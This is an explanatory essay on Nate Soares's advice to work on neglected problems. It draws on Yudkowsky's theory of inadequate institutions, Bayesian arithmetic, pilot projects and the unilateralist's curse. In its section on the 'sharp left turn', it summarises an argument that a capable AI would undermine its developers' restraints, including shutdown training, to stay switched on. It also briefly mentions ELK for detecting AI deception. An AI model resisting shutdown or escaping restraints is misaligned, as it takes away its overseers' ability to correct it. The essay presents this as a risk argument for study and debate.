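# Nate Soares's advice to work where everyone seems to be dropping the ball

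## What Soares advised, and why

Nate Soares is an AI safety researcher and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In February 2023 he wrote advice for people who fear that AI will end in disaster and want to help. As a heuristic for finding work, he suggested that they look for places where they feel shocked at how badly others are handling a problem and think they could do better, and then do it better.

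Soares's own field is alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, even when the systems are more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, which first aimed to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky realised that getting such a system to share human values was a separate problem, and the institute began working on it. MIRI now holds that alignment research will not succeed in time and that the world should stop developing AI until someone solves the problem. Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and AI also gave rise to LessWrong, a community blog that hosts much of the debate about alignment. The EA Forum, which shares some of LessWrong's readers, is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to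 do the most good with limited time and money.

Soares left Google for MIRI in 2014 and became MIRI's executive director in June 2015. He and Yudkowsky later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that a superintelligent AI built with present methods would almost certainly end human life. In *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, Gioino (2026) reports that Soares puts the odds that humanity has less than ten years left at better than even. Part of his advice depends on this pessimism.

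### The argument, step by step

Soares published *Focus on the places where you feel shocked everyone's dropping the ball* on LessWrong and the EA Forum on 2 February 2023, under the username So8res. MIRI also hosts a copy on its website. The post is a four-minute read, and he introduces it as advice he kept repeating in conversation.

Soares's advice has two conditions, though the title mentions only the first. Others must be handling something badly, and some part of you must think you could do it better. A gap, meaning a problem or task that nobody appears to be handling competently, meets the first condition. For Soares, being appalled at a gap is not enough if you have no idea what you would do about it. You may not have the necessary ability yet, as long as you have a live sense that you could acquire it.

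His first example concerns a colleague's health rather than research. Soares believed that this colleague produced a kind of alignment idea that nobody else did, and that low stamina limited how much of it the colleague could do. The year before, a man had come to Soares, reasoned from those beliefs, and asked why nobody had run the medical tests he could think of. Soares told him to go ahead and asked whether he needed money. He was not especially hopeful about the result, but trying would take little. The man had noticed that Soares's efforts to address the problem did not match how much he said he valued the colleague's work.

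Soares thinks shock helps because it gets people to try things. Most people who notice that nobody is doing some obvious thing assume that somebody has already tried it and failed, or that cleverer people have a reason to leave it alone. In Soares's view, this assumption keeps people from trying anything at all. It would be sound in what he calls "a more adequate world", a reference to Yudkowsky's theory of when institutions leave cheap, large improvements undone. A person who is shocked has dropped the assumption, at least for the moment, and so makes the attempt. This could be true even if most shocked people are mistaken about what they have found, and the post offers much more support for the idea that shock motivates people than for any idea about how often they are right.

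The second example is Paul Christiano, who led work on aligning language models at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center. Soares guesses that Christiano isn't sure he can solve the problem, but doesn't think it's clear that he can't, and sees obvious things to try that almost nobody else is looking at, so he is trying them. Soares gives the resulting research agenda only limited praise, calling it "at least internally coherent".

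He is harder on the third example, shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope helped to develop. The theory holds that training gives an AI many small motives, or "shards", which are triggered by particular situations and later compete and bargain to determine what the system wants. If so, developers might plant the right ones early. Soares calls the idea "basically unworkable". When Turner proposed a way to train an AI to make diamonds, Soares replied that it would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds, not a general intelligence. Yet he likes the attitude, which he paraphrases as disbelief that everyone else is missing a direct route to an aligned system. If anybody does save the world, he expects that person to have gone through a similar phase, following a path that looks absurdly neglected to them. On the two forums he adds "(Regardless of what I think.)",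 which MIRI's copy omits.

Soares uses the three as examples of the attitude, not as success stories. His reasons for admiring each one don't depend on what became of it.

He then contrasts the heuristic with a more orderly method, which is to read many research proposals, weigh the pros and cons of each, and join the one with the best justification. He suspects that this leads people to work that sounds "vaguely good on paper", though he grants that such work may also prove useful. He doesn't say what is wrong with comparing proposals, but his first example suggests that it limits people to ideas others have already proposed. No list of alignment research agendas would have included medical tests for a tired colleague. The orderly method does, however, provide a written chain of reasons from the work to the result that other people can check, which a feeling of shock does not.

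The advice is urgent because Soares does not think that "low-risk, low-reward, modest, incremental help" can save the world from its present position. He thinks big changes come from people pursuing something that part of them "believes in", which he distinguishes from thinking it likely to succeed. He applies the same standard to himself. When he wrote the advice, he saw no way to help much and was working through a backlog of things that might help a little, which he refused to call progress on the core problem. Readers who see no gap may do something else in good conscience.

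A made-up example shows how much the advice depends on this premise. Suppose one project is sure to produce one unit of progress, while another has a 2% chance of producing thirty. The safe project does better on average, 1 unit against 0.6. But if humanity still dies with anything under twenty units, the safe project achieves nothing on its own, while the long shot has a 2% chance of success. Twenty people with safe projects would also reach the threshold, so the long shot is better only if there is such a threshold and small contributions don't add up to it. Soares in effect denies that they will add up in time, and he had reasons from his own organization's work. In December 2020 he had written that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". Someone who expects steady work by many people to solve alignment has much less reason to prefer the project that nobody else will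 take on.

### The difference from the "hard bits" post of 2022

This advice differs from a complaint Soares had made seven months earlier, though both are about neglect. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, posted on 12 July 2022, Soares went through the field's research plans one by one and asked whether each engaged with one particular difficulty. He thought most did not, and he summed up his forecast as "death by problem not assailed".

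The difficulty is that capabilities generalise further than alignment. Soares expects some developer eventually to train a system that becomes very good at things far outside its training, such as physics or bioengineering, much as humans reached the moon without evolution ever having selected for rocket engineers. He calls this moment the sharp left turn. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he argues that the good behaviour developers trained in beforehand will not survive it. He compares this with natural selection, which got our ancestors to pass on their genes by giving them hunger and a liking for sex. When their descendants came to understand genetic fitness, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms.

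The argument behind the analogy is that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so they all make a system more competent, but nothing comparable gives it the goals its makers intended. Since a capable system can pursue almost any goal better if it stays switched on, the argument continues, its new competence will undermine whatever restraints the developers gave it. Soares imagines a laboratory that trains an AI to accept shutdown in video games and to answer moral questions well, and concludes that alignment was easy after all. In his story, the training works until the sharp left turn and then fails. But Pope, of shard theory, published a post in April 2023 denying that evolution is evidence for a sharp left turn at all.

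In the 2022 post Soares says which problem is neglected, but in 2023 he tells readers to go by their own sense of what is neglected, even where he disagrees with it. The two pieces of advice can lead the same person to different work, and Christiano's research is the clearest example. Part of it is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a plan to train a second system alongside an AI to report what the AI knows, including whether it is contemplating deception, and to use the reports to train away the bad behaviour. In July 2022 Soares listed ELK among at least nine approaches that, in his view, either assume the key problem away or hope to avoid facing it. He argued that after the turn, the second system might no longer be able to read the AI's concepts. If it did keep pace, developers would have to keep the second system honest instead.

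Going by the 2022 post, a newcomer who finds ELK obviously promising and can't believe how few people work on it should drop it for something aimed at the hard part, perhaps John Wentworth's natural abstractions. This is the hypothesis that different minds arrive at concepts in a common format, which people could learn to read in an AI. Soares didn't expect the agenda to succeed, but he thought success would solve a big piece of the right problem, and hardly anyone was working on it. Going by the 2023 post, the same newcomer should work on ELK and take Christiano as a model.

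Soares's advice partly fits what he had written in 2022, when he asked for more attempts and did not want people to filter them by his own optimism. He wrote that a hundred largely uncorrelated agendas would start to make him think the odds were good, and people who follow their own perceptions will produce less correlated agendas than people who all defer to him. But he was counting only agendas that would deal with the hard problem if they worked, and his heuristic doesn't exclude the others. A newcomer can be sincerely shocked at the neglect of a side issue, and in 2022 Soares was complaining that most newcomers ended up on side issues.

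Soares's own ranking also changed. His 2022 post lists "superbabies", raising human intelligence by genetic means, among the ways around the problem, but he doubted there was time for it. By January 2024, according to a footnote in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, he and Yudkowsky both believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability and should pursue human cognitive enhancement instead. Anyone who had picked a project from the 2022 list because Soares approved of it would have found that his priorities had changed eighteen months later.

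### How readers received it

In June 2026 the post had 488 points and 65 comments on LessWrong, where it ranked sixth by points among posts from 2023, and 92 points on the EA Forum. Replying to Soares on the EA Forum, William Kiely wrote that he seldom worked in this frame of mind but had been in it for some of the highest-impact things he had done. David Johnston wondered whether people prone to impostor syndrome might notice the same gap and conclude that they were the ones missing something.

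A LessWrong moderator also curated the post, selecting it for wider attention. The moderator found the heuristic useful but wanted more than "vague intuitions" in its favour, and asked how anyone would control for survivorship bias. Kiely's comment illustrates the difficulty, since people readily remember the hunch that led to their best work but are much less likely to remember hunches that led nowhere.

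Soares's post received its highest honour later, in the site's annual review, where users vote on which posts from an earlier year have lasted best. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, users wrote 6,264 posts in 2023 and nominated 662 of them, and 408 people voted. Soares's post came second, behind a paper on keeping AI systems safe even when they try to subvert their overseers. The organisers gave more weight to the votes of users with a longer record of well-liked contributions, in a few cases up to about fourteen times as much, so the result leans towards the site's established members. The vote measured readers' esteem for the post, not whether its advice works, which depends on how many people have acted on it and what came of their projects, including the failures.

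## Telling a real gap from a hidden obstacle

Shock is evidence of a real gap only if people feel it more often at real gaps than at false ones. A newcomer may feel the same shock whether the field has missed something or the newcomer can't see the hidden obstacle, meaning the reason capable people left the gap alone. A LessWrong user who reviewed Soares's post wanted a companion essay about this, because a ball that everyone seems to be dropping sometimes has a hidden hard part. The reviewer thought the long version might already be Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), which is about when a person should expect to do something unusually well.

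### Efficient, inadequate and exploitable systems

Yudkowsky begins with the stock market, where he thinks outsiders should trust their own perceptions least. Economists call a price efficient if you can't predict its average movement from anything you know. Short-term prices of heavily traded shares are close to efficient, because thousands of well-paid people with powerful computers hunt for errors, and whoever finds one makes money by correcting it. Yudkowsky compares an apparent bargain there to a $20 bill that has lain on the floor of Grand Central Station for hours, which is probably fake or glued down. But a $20 bill on a quiet street is worth picking up.

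Most institutions have no such mechanism for correcting errors. Yudkowsky calls a system inadequate if it leaves cheap, large improvements undone, as a health service would if it ignored a known way to save ten thousand lives for ten dollars each. He calls it exploitable only if an outsider could close the gap with the effort available, and an inadequate system may not be. During the 2016 US presidential election, the betting site PredictIt put Hillary Clinton's chances at 60% while another, BetFair, put them at 80%. Anyone who bought Clinton at 60 cents on PredictIt and Trump at 20 cents on BetFair would have paid 80 cents for a certain dollar, a return of 25%. The hidden obstacles were that US law kept Americans off BetFair, and that PredictIt took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals and capped each bet at $850. Yudkowsky reckoned that betting on Clinton alone would earn him about $30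 after tax, which wasn't worth the trouble. Without those rules, other people would already have closed the gap between the two prices.

Soares thinks novices often mistake a hidden obstacle for a real gap. They see an institution doing its stated job badly and conclude that someone better at the job could take over. But the people inside are already competing as hard as they can for publications, grants and prestige, and the newcomer would have to beat them at that too.

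### Why cheap improvements go undone

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of inadequacy into three groups. In one, the people who make a decision don't benefit from getting it right. The governors of Japan's central bank, for example, earn no bonus when the economy grows, so they can persist in a mistake that costs the country a great deal.

Another is asymmetric information, where one side knows something and can't prove it to the other. A buyer who can't tell a good used car from a bad one offers a low price for both, so sellers of good cars leave the market. Yudkowsky sees the same problem in the treatment of babies who need intravenous feeding. For decades American hospitals gave them a formula whose only fat was soybean oil. In a trial he cites, 18 of 49 babies on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of 42 on fish oil. In 2012 only one American hospital could supply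 the better formula, and nobody could legally sell it across state lines. People who knew about this could warn the public, but the public hears so many warnings that it can't easily tell which ones deserve attention.

The remaining cause is a bad Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing what they do alone, even though everyone would gain if they all changed together. Buyers and sellers use the classified-ads site Craigslist because the other group is there, so the first person to move to a better site would find nobody to trade with.

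Yudkowsky uses a toy model of academic research to show when one person can fix such a system. In the model, researchers take on any project that earns two citations per day of work, and funders pay for anything that brings them enough prestige per dollar. A project that would save many lives but bring few citations and little prestige goes undone. If the funders cared about lives instead, one altruistic researcher could get the project done. But when both groups have the wrong incentives, an altruistic researcher can't find a funder, and an altruistic funder can't find a researcher. Yudkowsky therefore expects that individuals, unless they are billionaires, can rarely repair a grossly inadequate system, though they can often do better for themselves or their families.

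So anyone who feels shocked can ask how many other people would have to change what they do before the improvement could happen. The man who offered to run medical tests on Soares's colleague needed the colleague's consent and perhaps some money. A person appalled by academic publishing needs editors, authors and hiring committees to change at the same time. Both may be right that something is badly wrong, but only the first has found a gap that one person can close.

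### How often to expect to be right

Yudkowsky wrote the book partly to argue against what he calls modest epistemology, the view that one should rarely trust one's own reasoning over that of experts or the majority. The software developer Hal Finney, for instance, adopted the majority's opinion by default and departed from it only for strong reasons. Defenders of this view can point to the original study of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who scored in the bottom half of a test thought they had beaten about 60% of the others, while people in the top half thought they had beaten about 70%. A feeling of competence tracks ability only weakly, and Soares's heuristic relies on such a feeling.

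Yudkowsky complains that modest people doubt themselves just as much whether they are judging a stock market or a committee with no incentive to get things right. He thinks they should look at the incentives in each case, then test their guess and update on the result.

Yudkowsky is nearly as worried about the opposite mistake, which is to see inadequacy everywhere. A careless observer can argue that anything is inadequate, and so learns nothing about any particular case. A cynic, in his example, explains the babies' deaths by supposing that parents don't really care about their infants. That is easy to check, since some parents drove for hours every month to buy the fish-oil formula in Boston. Yudkowsky made the mistake himself when, after reading attacks on string theory, he bet $25 at even odds that physicists would not find the Higgs boson. By then, experiments had already ruled out 90%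 of the possible range for its mass. Physicists found it in the remaining 10%, and he stopped making bets like that.

Yudkowsky's estimates of how often an outsider can succeed depend on the task. He expects a person to substantially improve on civilisation's knowledge zero to two times in a lifetime, each time after years of work. About once a year, a person might spend a few weeks combining the work of existing dissenters into something that works better for them than the standard option. People can pick the right side in a dispute between experts much more often, because this takes far less work than making an original contribution to a healthy field. He compares picking a side to guessing which of four runners will win a fifty-kilometre race, and making an original contribution to winning the race.

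These are guesses from one man's experience, but the task he puts at zero to two is the one a newcomer takes on by trying to start a new research direction in alignment. The newcomer's best reply is that alignment is not a healthy field. Yudkowsky says that almost nobody worked on it before 2015, and he thinks it would have been a mistake to conclude from academics' lack of interest that there was nothing useful to do.

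### Two tests of the theory

Yudkowsky supports his case with two main anecdotes, and he admits that he cherry-picked both. In the first, he read bloggers such as the economist Scott Sumner and concluded that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money and costing the country trillions of dollars. In 2013, under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, the bank set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reports that Japan's inflation-adjusted output immediately grew by 2.3% after a falling trend, and he took this as confirmation.

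In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Barnett (2023) compared this account with official figures. Japan's output had not been falling before 2013, except in the Great Recession. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, and Barnett saw no change of trend after Kuroda's arrival. The Bank of Japan aimed for 2% inflation but did not achieve sustained inflation before 2022. Barnett objects to Yudkowsky's use of the episode as proof that an outsider had known better than the experts. He doesn't conclude that printing money was wrong, and he knows of no strong disagreement with Sumner.

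One reader replied that low inflation meant the bank had never fully carried out the recommended policy, so nobody had tested Yudkowsky's claim. That may be right, but it would mean the prediction was untested, not confirmed. Barnett replied that if the old policy had cost trillions, even a partial correction should have had a noticeable effect. Sumner said he thought the new policy had raised Japan's output for a time, but that "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive.

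Yudkowsky was probably right about the direction of the error but wrong about its size and the evidence. Another reader pointed out that the case would be poor evidence against modesty even if he had been right throughout, since a modest person could also have sided with economists who had a good record of prediction. None of this undermines the theory of incentives, which didn't depend on Japanese growth figures. But Yudkowsky, a clever outsider who had thought hard about overconfidence, still accepted a number that supported his view without checking the years before it, and a shocked newcomer is likely to do the same.

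In the second anecdote, Yudkowsky's wife had severe winter depression, or seasonal affective disorder. The standard treatment, a 10,000-lux light box, had not helped her, but a stay in sunny Chile had, so Yudkowsky reasoned that she needed more light. He searched online, found no record of anyone trying it, and spent about $600 on 130 LED bulbs for their home. Her symptoms mostly went away in the first winter and partly in the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights. He did not think he could sell the idea or get famous from it, so in his terms the gap was exploitable for treating his wife but not for making money.

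A reader later pointed him to a blogger his search had missed, who had already tried much brighter light and written about it. A 2024 review, *The Role of Water-Soluble Vitamins and Vitamin D in Prevention and Treatment*, describes a later randomised trial with 62 participants. Some received bright light throughout a room at home for six hours a day, and the others used a 10,000-lux light box for thirty minutes a day. Symptoms improved by similar amounts in both groups.

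The result fits the idea that a bright room helps, but it doesn't show that a bright room works better than a box. The trial had no untreated group, so some of the improvement in both groups may have come from expectation or the passage of time. Yudkowsky's claim was also about people the box had already failed to help, and the trial did not single them out. *Efficacy of Collimated Light Therapy for Seasonal Affective Disorder* (Giordano, Longo and colleagues, 2025) has since described a plan for another trial. It would use a curved reflector behind an LED to light a whole room with parallel beams, like sunlight, for at least six hours a day, and compare this with the box after four weeks. The researchers expect the room to work better, but they have not reported results in this paper.

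This case reflects better on Yudkowsky than the Japanese one does. He found an idea that researchers later thought worth a trial, he could test it cheaply, and he wrote that he would be moderately surprised if it worked reliably. Still, one reader objected that a success chosen in hindsight can't show how well the method works across many cases whose answers nobody knows in advance.

### What other people know

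Ricki Heicklen, a former trader, has written that adverse selection is a problem well beyond financial markets. Adverse selection means the deals still open to you tend to be the ones that better-informed people have turned down, which is a reason to ask what they know that you don't before accepting one. Similarly, a neglected project is open to a newcomer because everyone who came earlier has left it.

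In a discussion under the first chapter of Yudkowsky's book, one reader wondered whether to buy the new iPhone on its first day and resell it in Argentina, where iPhones were very expensive. The reader's roommate argued that few people both spoke Spanish well enough to deal on the black market there and were willing to queue at three in the morning. An Argentine reader who had looked into similar schemes replied that import duties, sales tax, customs fees and time had probably cancelled out the profit. He added that people should distrust such opportunities even when they have a plausible story about why their own circumstances are special.

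The comments under Soares's post contain similar exchanges. One person had heard that alignment research had plenty of money, and was amazed that researchers might be cleaning their own flats and going without private doctors. Another commenter replied that the field did not have plenty of money. Someone else couldn't believe that nobody was testing people for "security mindset", a computer-security term for a way of thinking about how systems fail, which Yudkowsky links to understanding the risks of AI. A reply explained that they had misunderstood the term, which they accepted, though they still thought a test should be possible. In each case, a single reply from someone better informed showed that the gap either didn't exist or wasn't what the commenter had thought.

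Another commenter said that whenever they tried something ambitious, they soon found that somebody had already done it better or shown why it couldn't work. This happened less in mathematics after they took a degree in it, partly, they thought, because formal education had taught them what people already knew. If so, shock at an apparent gap becomes a more reliable sign of a real one as a person learns the field, though it may also become rarer.

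Heicklen's argument is strongest in fields that many capable people have examined, and few have examined alignment. The blogger titotal makes the related point that ten people in a small field can share one mistake because they may have read the same essays and learned from one another, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than ten independent opinions. A co-founder of AI Safety Support, which helped people enter the field, commented on Soares's post that most of the newcomers she had met were too ready to follow authority, and that a short conversation about how young the field was usually changed this.

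A derivatives trader with more than twenty years' experience, commenting on Yudkowsky's book, said he had seen real mispricing persist when the product was new, demand for it was growing very quickly, or the market around it was changing fast. He had once persuaded a reluctant bank to buy options that he thought all the other banks were pricing wrongly, and he made a good deal of money. Alignment fits his conditions quite well. But he attributed the mispricing partly to rapid growth, which brings in people who know less than those already there, and a shocked newcomer may be one of them.

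### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented, but they show how much work shock and asking can each do. Imagine 1,000 apparent gaps, of which 100 are real, so that the chance of a gap being real is 10% before anyone feels anything. Suppose a person feels shock at 80% of the real gaps and 30% of the false ones. That makes 80 real gaps and 270 false ones, and the chance that a shocking gap is real is

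80 / (80 + 270) ≈ 23%.

Shock has more than doubled the odds, and the person is still probably wrong. Now suppose they ask informed people why nobody has closed the gap, which also guards against doing harm. No sound objection comes back for 90% of the real gaps and 20% of the false ones. This leaves 72 real gaps and 54 false ones, so the chance rises to

72 / (72 + 54) ≈ 57%.

If someone does reply with a sound objection, the chance drops to about 4%. In this example, the answer to a simple question is more informative than the feeling that prompted it.

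If a second informed person has thought about the matter independently and also has no sound objection, the chance that the gap is real rises from 57% to about 86%. If that person merely repeats what the first one believes, which titotal's point about small fields suggests may happen, the chance stays at 57%. The calculation also assumes that the person asking can recognise a sound objection. Someone who dismisses half of the sound objections would accept 60% of the false gaps as real instead of 20%, and the chance after asking the first person would be less than a third.

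The starting chance matters just as much. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know a better way of doing something will fail to make money from it 99 times out of 100. If the starting chance is 1%, shock and a round of questions that turns up no obstacle raise it to only about 11%.

If a person is shocked by everything, all 1,000 gaps pass the first test, and the chance that any one of them is real stays at 10%. Asking then leaves 90 real gaps and 180 false ones, which raises the chance to 33%. This arithmetic supports Yudkowsky's warning about people who see inadequacy everywhere. Their shock, however strong, doesn't help them tell real gaps from false ones, so they depend entirely on what other people tell them.

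The same calculation applies to the people prone to impostor syndrome whom David Johnston had in mind. If they never feel shock, its absence doesn't suggest that a gap is false. They too start with a 10% chance that the gap is real and reach 33% by asking. Under Soares's heuristic they would never ask, so they would do better to ask about any gap they notice, whether or not it shocks them.

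## Deciding whether to act

Someone who has been shocked by a gap and asked informed people about it may still think the odds that the gap is real are only slightly better than even, and their chance of closing it is lower still. Soares doesn't require good odds before starting, but he does ask that some part of the person "believe in" the plan. He means that when they picture carrying it out, they see no obstacle, and so expect either success or "a very concrete lesson".

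### What it means to "believe in" a plan

In Soares's sense, a person can believe in a plan while suspecting that it won't work for some hidden reason, because trying it will test the suspicion. He distinguishes this belief from a willingness to persist through difficulty, which he also thinks is useful.

A person can see no obstacle to a plan and still expect it to fail, because the two judgements can rest on different evidence. They see no obstacle because of what they know about this plan, and they give it a low probability because many other plans also had no visible obstacle and failed. Alex Turner recalled giving shard theory about a 5% chance of being a direct and fairly short path to solving alignment. He decided that was enough to stake some of his reputation on it, though he expected to end up looking a little silly.

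The concrete lesson is harder to get. Someone who plans to read about alignment for a year and see what turns up will notice no obstacles, but only because the plan has so few steps where one could appear. If nothing comes of the year, they won't know why. To learn something definite, they would have to decide beforehand what should happen at each step.

A year after Soares's post, Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning, analysed the same phrase in *Believing In* (2024). At an early CFAR session, she had asked volunteers to write down something they believed, so that they could discuss how the world would look if it were true or false. They wrote things like "kindness" and "the environment". She came to think that people use "belief" for two things. One is a prediction, which is like a bet on an outcome that the belief doesn't affect.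 The other is "believing in" something, which is more like backing a project on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. You commit resources because you expect the investment to do good, and your commitment helps bring the result about. In her example, Bob can put a great deal into launching a bakery, and keep going through hardship, without being very surprised if it fails.

Soares describes believing in a plan as noticing something about it, while Salamon describes it as choosing to do something. The difference matters when a gap needs several people. Someone may see that the obstacle is that nobody else has committed, and commit publicly to remove it. They believe in the project in Salamon's sense, but hardly in Soares's, because they can see an obstacle.

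Both writers separate commitment to a goal from the probability of reaching it, which takes practice. Salamon spent about 20 hours on difficult games, fully trying to win while knowing that she probably wouldn't. She also finds it useful to aim for finishing a hard email in three hours, even when she predicts that it will take longer, because the target helps her decide how much time to give each sentence. A LessWrong reviewer suspected that this was partly self-deception. *Little Echo* begins with "I believe that we will win", a slogan from an advertisement for the US men's team at the 2014 World Cup, which the team did not win. The piece endorses Salamon's distinction, but also cites Yudkowsky's rule that beliefs are for being true, and that if you need a good thing to happen, you should use a plan.

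### Testing the plan cheaply

One commenter on Soares's post passed on the advice to "maximize return on failure", which means preferring projects whose failure would be quick, cheap and conclusive, teach you a lot, and leave something useful for other people. The commenter thought this advice was more useful for choosing among ideas than for finding them.

An invented example shows how much a cheap failure is worth. Suppose a project takes 50 weeks, has a 10% chance of success, and is worth 300 weeks of work if it succeeds. Someone who starts it outright loses 20 weeks on average:

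0.1 × 300 − 50 = −20.

Now suppose a two-week pilot reliably reveals whether the project will work. The person always pays for the pilot, but spends the 50 weeks only in the one case in ten where the project will succeed:

0.1 × (300 − 50) − 2 = 23.

The project still has only a 10% chance, but failure now takes up two weeks instead of fifty. The example also shows the danger of letting commitment to a project raise the estimate of its chances. Someone whose enthusiasm doubles their estimate to 20% will calculate that starting outright gains 10 weeks, and may skip the pilot.

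Real pilots sometimes give the wrong result. If 80% of the projects that would work pass this one, along with 20% of those that wouldn't, the average gain falls from 23 weeks to 9. Wrong approvals do more damage than wrong rejections here because most such projects are bad, so a pilot should be hard to pass when the odds of success are low. The average gain is still 10.5 weeks if half of the good projects fail the pilot and no bad ones pass, but it is only half a week if all the good projects pass and half of the bad ones do too.

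A person can also spend two weeks on a failed pilot and learn nothing. If they still think the project has a 10% chance afterwards, a successful pilot wouldn't have changed their mind either, since their estimates after the two possible results have to average out to the 10% they started with. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt warns in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* that a failed experiment may have tried only 0.1% of the ways to carry out an idea. He therefore asks why each attempt failed and whether similar attempts would fail for the same reason. A valuable enough lesson from failure can even justify starting the full project without a pilot. In the example, the full project breaks even if that lesson would be worth about 22 weeks to the person or to others.

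Which part of a plan the pilot tests also matters. Steinhardt used to do the easy parts of a project first, and often found that a fundamental obstacle in the hard part made that work useless. He now starts with whatever gives the most information per hour, which isn't always the hardest part. Suppose a project needs both an easy task that takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and a hard one that takes four hours and has a 40% chance. Doing the easy task first gives a 10% chance of avoiding four hours' work, which saves 24 minutes on average. Doing the hard one first gives a 60% chance of avoiding 30 minutes' work, which saves 18. If the hard task took only two hours, it should come first. Miranda (2026) gives researchers a simpler rule, which is to find the one assumption that would make the whole project fail if it were wrong, and test it with the experiment that answers the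 question using the fewest resources.

Before he worked this way, Steinhardt made little progress for over a year. Afterwards he finished a project every four months on average. He had also made other changes, so the method may not explain all of the improvement.

Another commenter relaxed Soares's condition that you should think you could do the job better. Some of this person's most fruitful projects began when they seriously doubted they could do the job correctly but felt that someone should at least try. If nobody is doing the job, even a mediocre attempt may be an improvement. But a weak attempt can persuade other people that somebody is already handling the problem. For example, when a reader asked why nobody was paying for help with alignment researchers' everyday needs, another pointed to a fund that had been "coming soon" for several months. A doubtful volunteer can reduce this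 risk by openly reporting their progress and announcing if they give up.

### When a project could do harm

In these calculations the worst result is wasted time, but some projects can leave other people worse off. Linch, a commenter on the EA Forum, asked how to distinguish Soares's advice from harmful unilateral action, and joked that it would be uninformative to say "just do the good type". Henry Sleight replied that one obvious rule is to ask people why they have left a gap before trying to fill it. The man who wanted to run medical tests had gone to Soares first, and Soares knew enough to warn him of any harm. Sleight thought people would need a few such rules to act safely, but he gave only this one.

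The danger Linch had in mind doesn't depend on bad motives. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who could each take the same action alone. They all want what is best for everyone, and each acts if their own estimate of the action's value is above zero. The action therefore happens if even one person overestimates it badly enough. Suppose its true value is −1 and people's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. One person alone will wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten people will do so is

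1 − (1 − 0.159)¹⁰ ≈ 82%.

Good actions don't have the same problem. If the true value is +1, someone will almost always act, because all ten people would have to underestimate it badly for nothing to happen.

A small trial is safe only if someone can stop it. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". The import was small and cheap, but the rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

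Soares's heuristic makes this problem worse for risky projects, because the person most shocked that nobody has acted is likely to be the one with the highest estimate of the action's value. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes ten reliable organisations that share the goal of protecting AI systems from mistreatment. Nine correctly decide that it is too early to make this a political issue. The tenth disagrees and makes it one anyway, so the other nine's correct judgement does not prevent the mistake.

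Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. One way is to require a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it. In a version of their model where actions are as likely to be good as bad, the best threshold is 0.54 if two people could act and 1 if four could. With four people and a true value of −1, a threshold of 1 lowers the chance that someone mistakenly acts from about 50% to 9%. It also raises the chance that all four pass up an action worth +1 from almost zero to about 6%.

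Voting works much better. If the ten people in the earlier example acted only when a majority was in favour, they would go wrong about 0.2% of the time instead of 82%. The improvement depends heavily on their errors being independent. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the majority would be wrong 16% of the time, just as often as one person.

The curse also works in reverse, when any one person can block a project. If a project's true value is +1 and ten advisers judge it independently, there is an 82% chance that at least one will think it harmful. Someone who follows Sleight's rule should therefore weigh the reasons they hear rather than treat every objection as a veto.

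Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the Pentagon Papers presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, but he did it anyway and revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Such mavericks may look good in hindsight because people remember their successes better than their failures, or because earlier societies were so deferential that the unilateralist's curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. David Hornbein draws on this concession in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* (2020). His argument has some force for alignment if newcomers are as ready to follow authority as the co-founder of AI Safety Support found them. It gives them a good reason to pursue unpopular research ideas, but a much weaker one to take irreversible steps.

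### What rational people would do

*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, posted on LessWrong in 2023, accepts the mathematics of the curse but points out that it applies only to people who act naively on their own impressions. Suppose that three scientists could each publish the same risky paper, which is equally likely to be good or bad for the world, and that each scientist's impression of it is right 75% of the time. A rational scientist notices that their choice matters only if nobody else publishes. If the other two act on their impressions, their silence means that both think the paper harmful. Even if the rational scientist's own impression is favourable, the chance that the paper is good is then only 25%, so they should stay silent.

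But the others can reason in the same way. If everyone stays silent whatever they think, no one can learn anything from the silence, and each scientist should trust their own impression again. The stable solution is for scientists with a favourable impression to publish only some of the time. If there are fifteen scientists, each one who has a favourable impression should publish with a probability of about 15%.

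A harmful paper then appears about 43% of the time, according to the formulas in *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, compared with 99% if everyone follows their own impression. The fifteen scientists also fail to publish a good paper about 18% of the time. Averaged over good and harmful papers, they make the wrong decision 30% of the time, compared with 25% if any one of them decided for everyone and less than 2% if they took a majority vote. The post recommends collaboration for this reason.

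The reply also assumes that the scientists share the same values, that their impressions are independent and equally accurate, that they know how many others could publish, and that they can rely on those others to reason just as carefully. Bostrom and colleagues had considered this kind of reasoning and doubted that people could usually manage it. The post cites evidence that some do, including a study in which firms bidding in US federal auctions were impressively rational.

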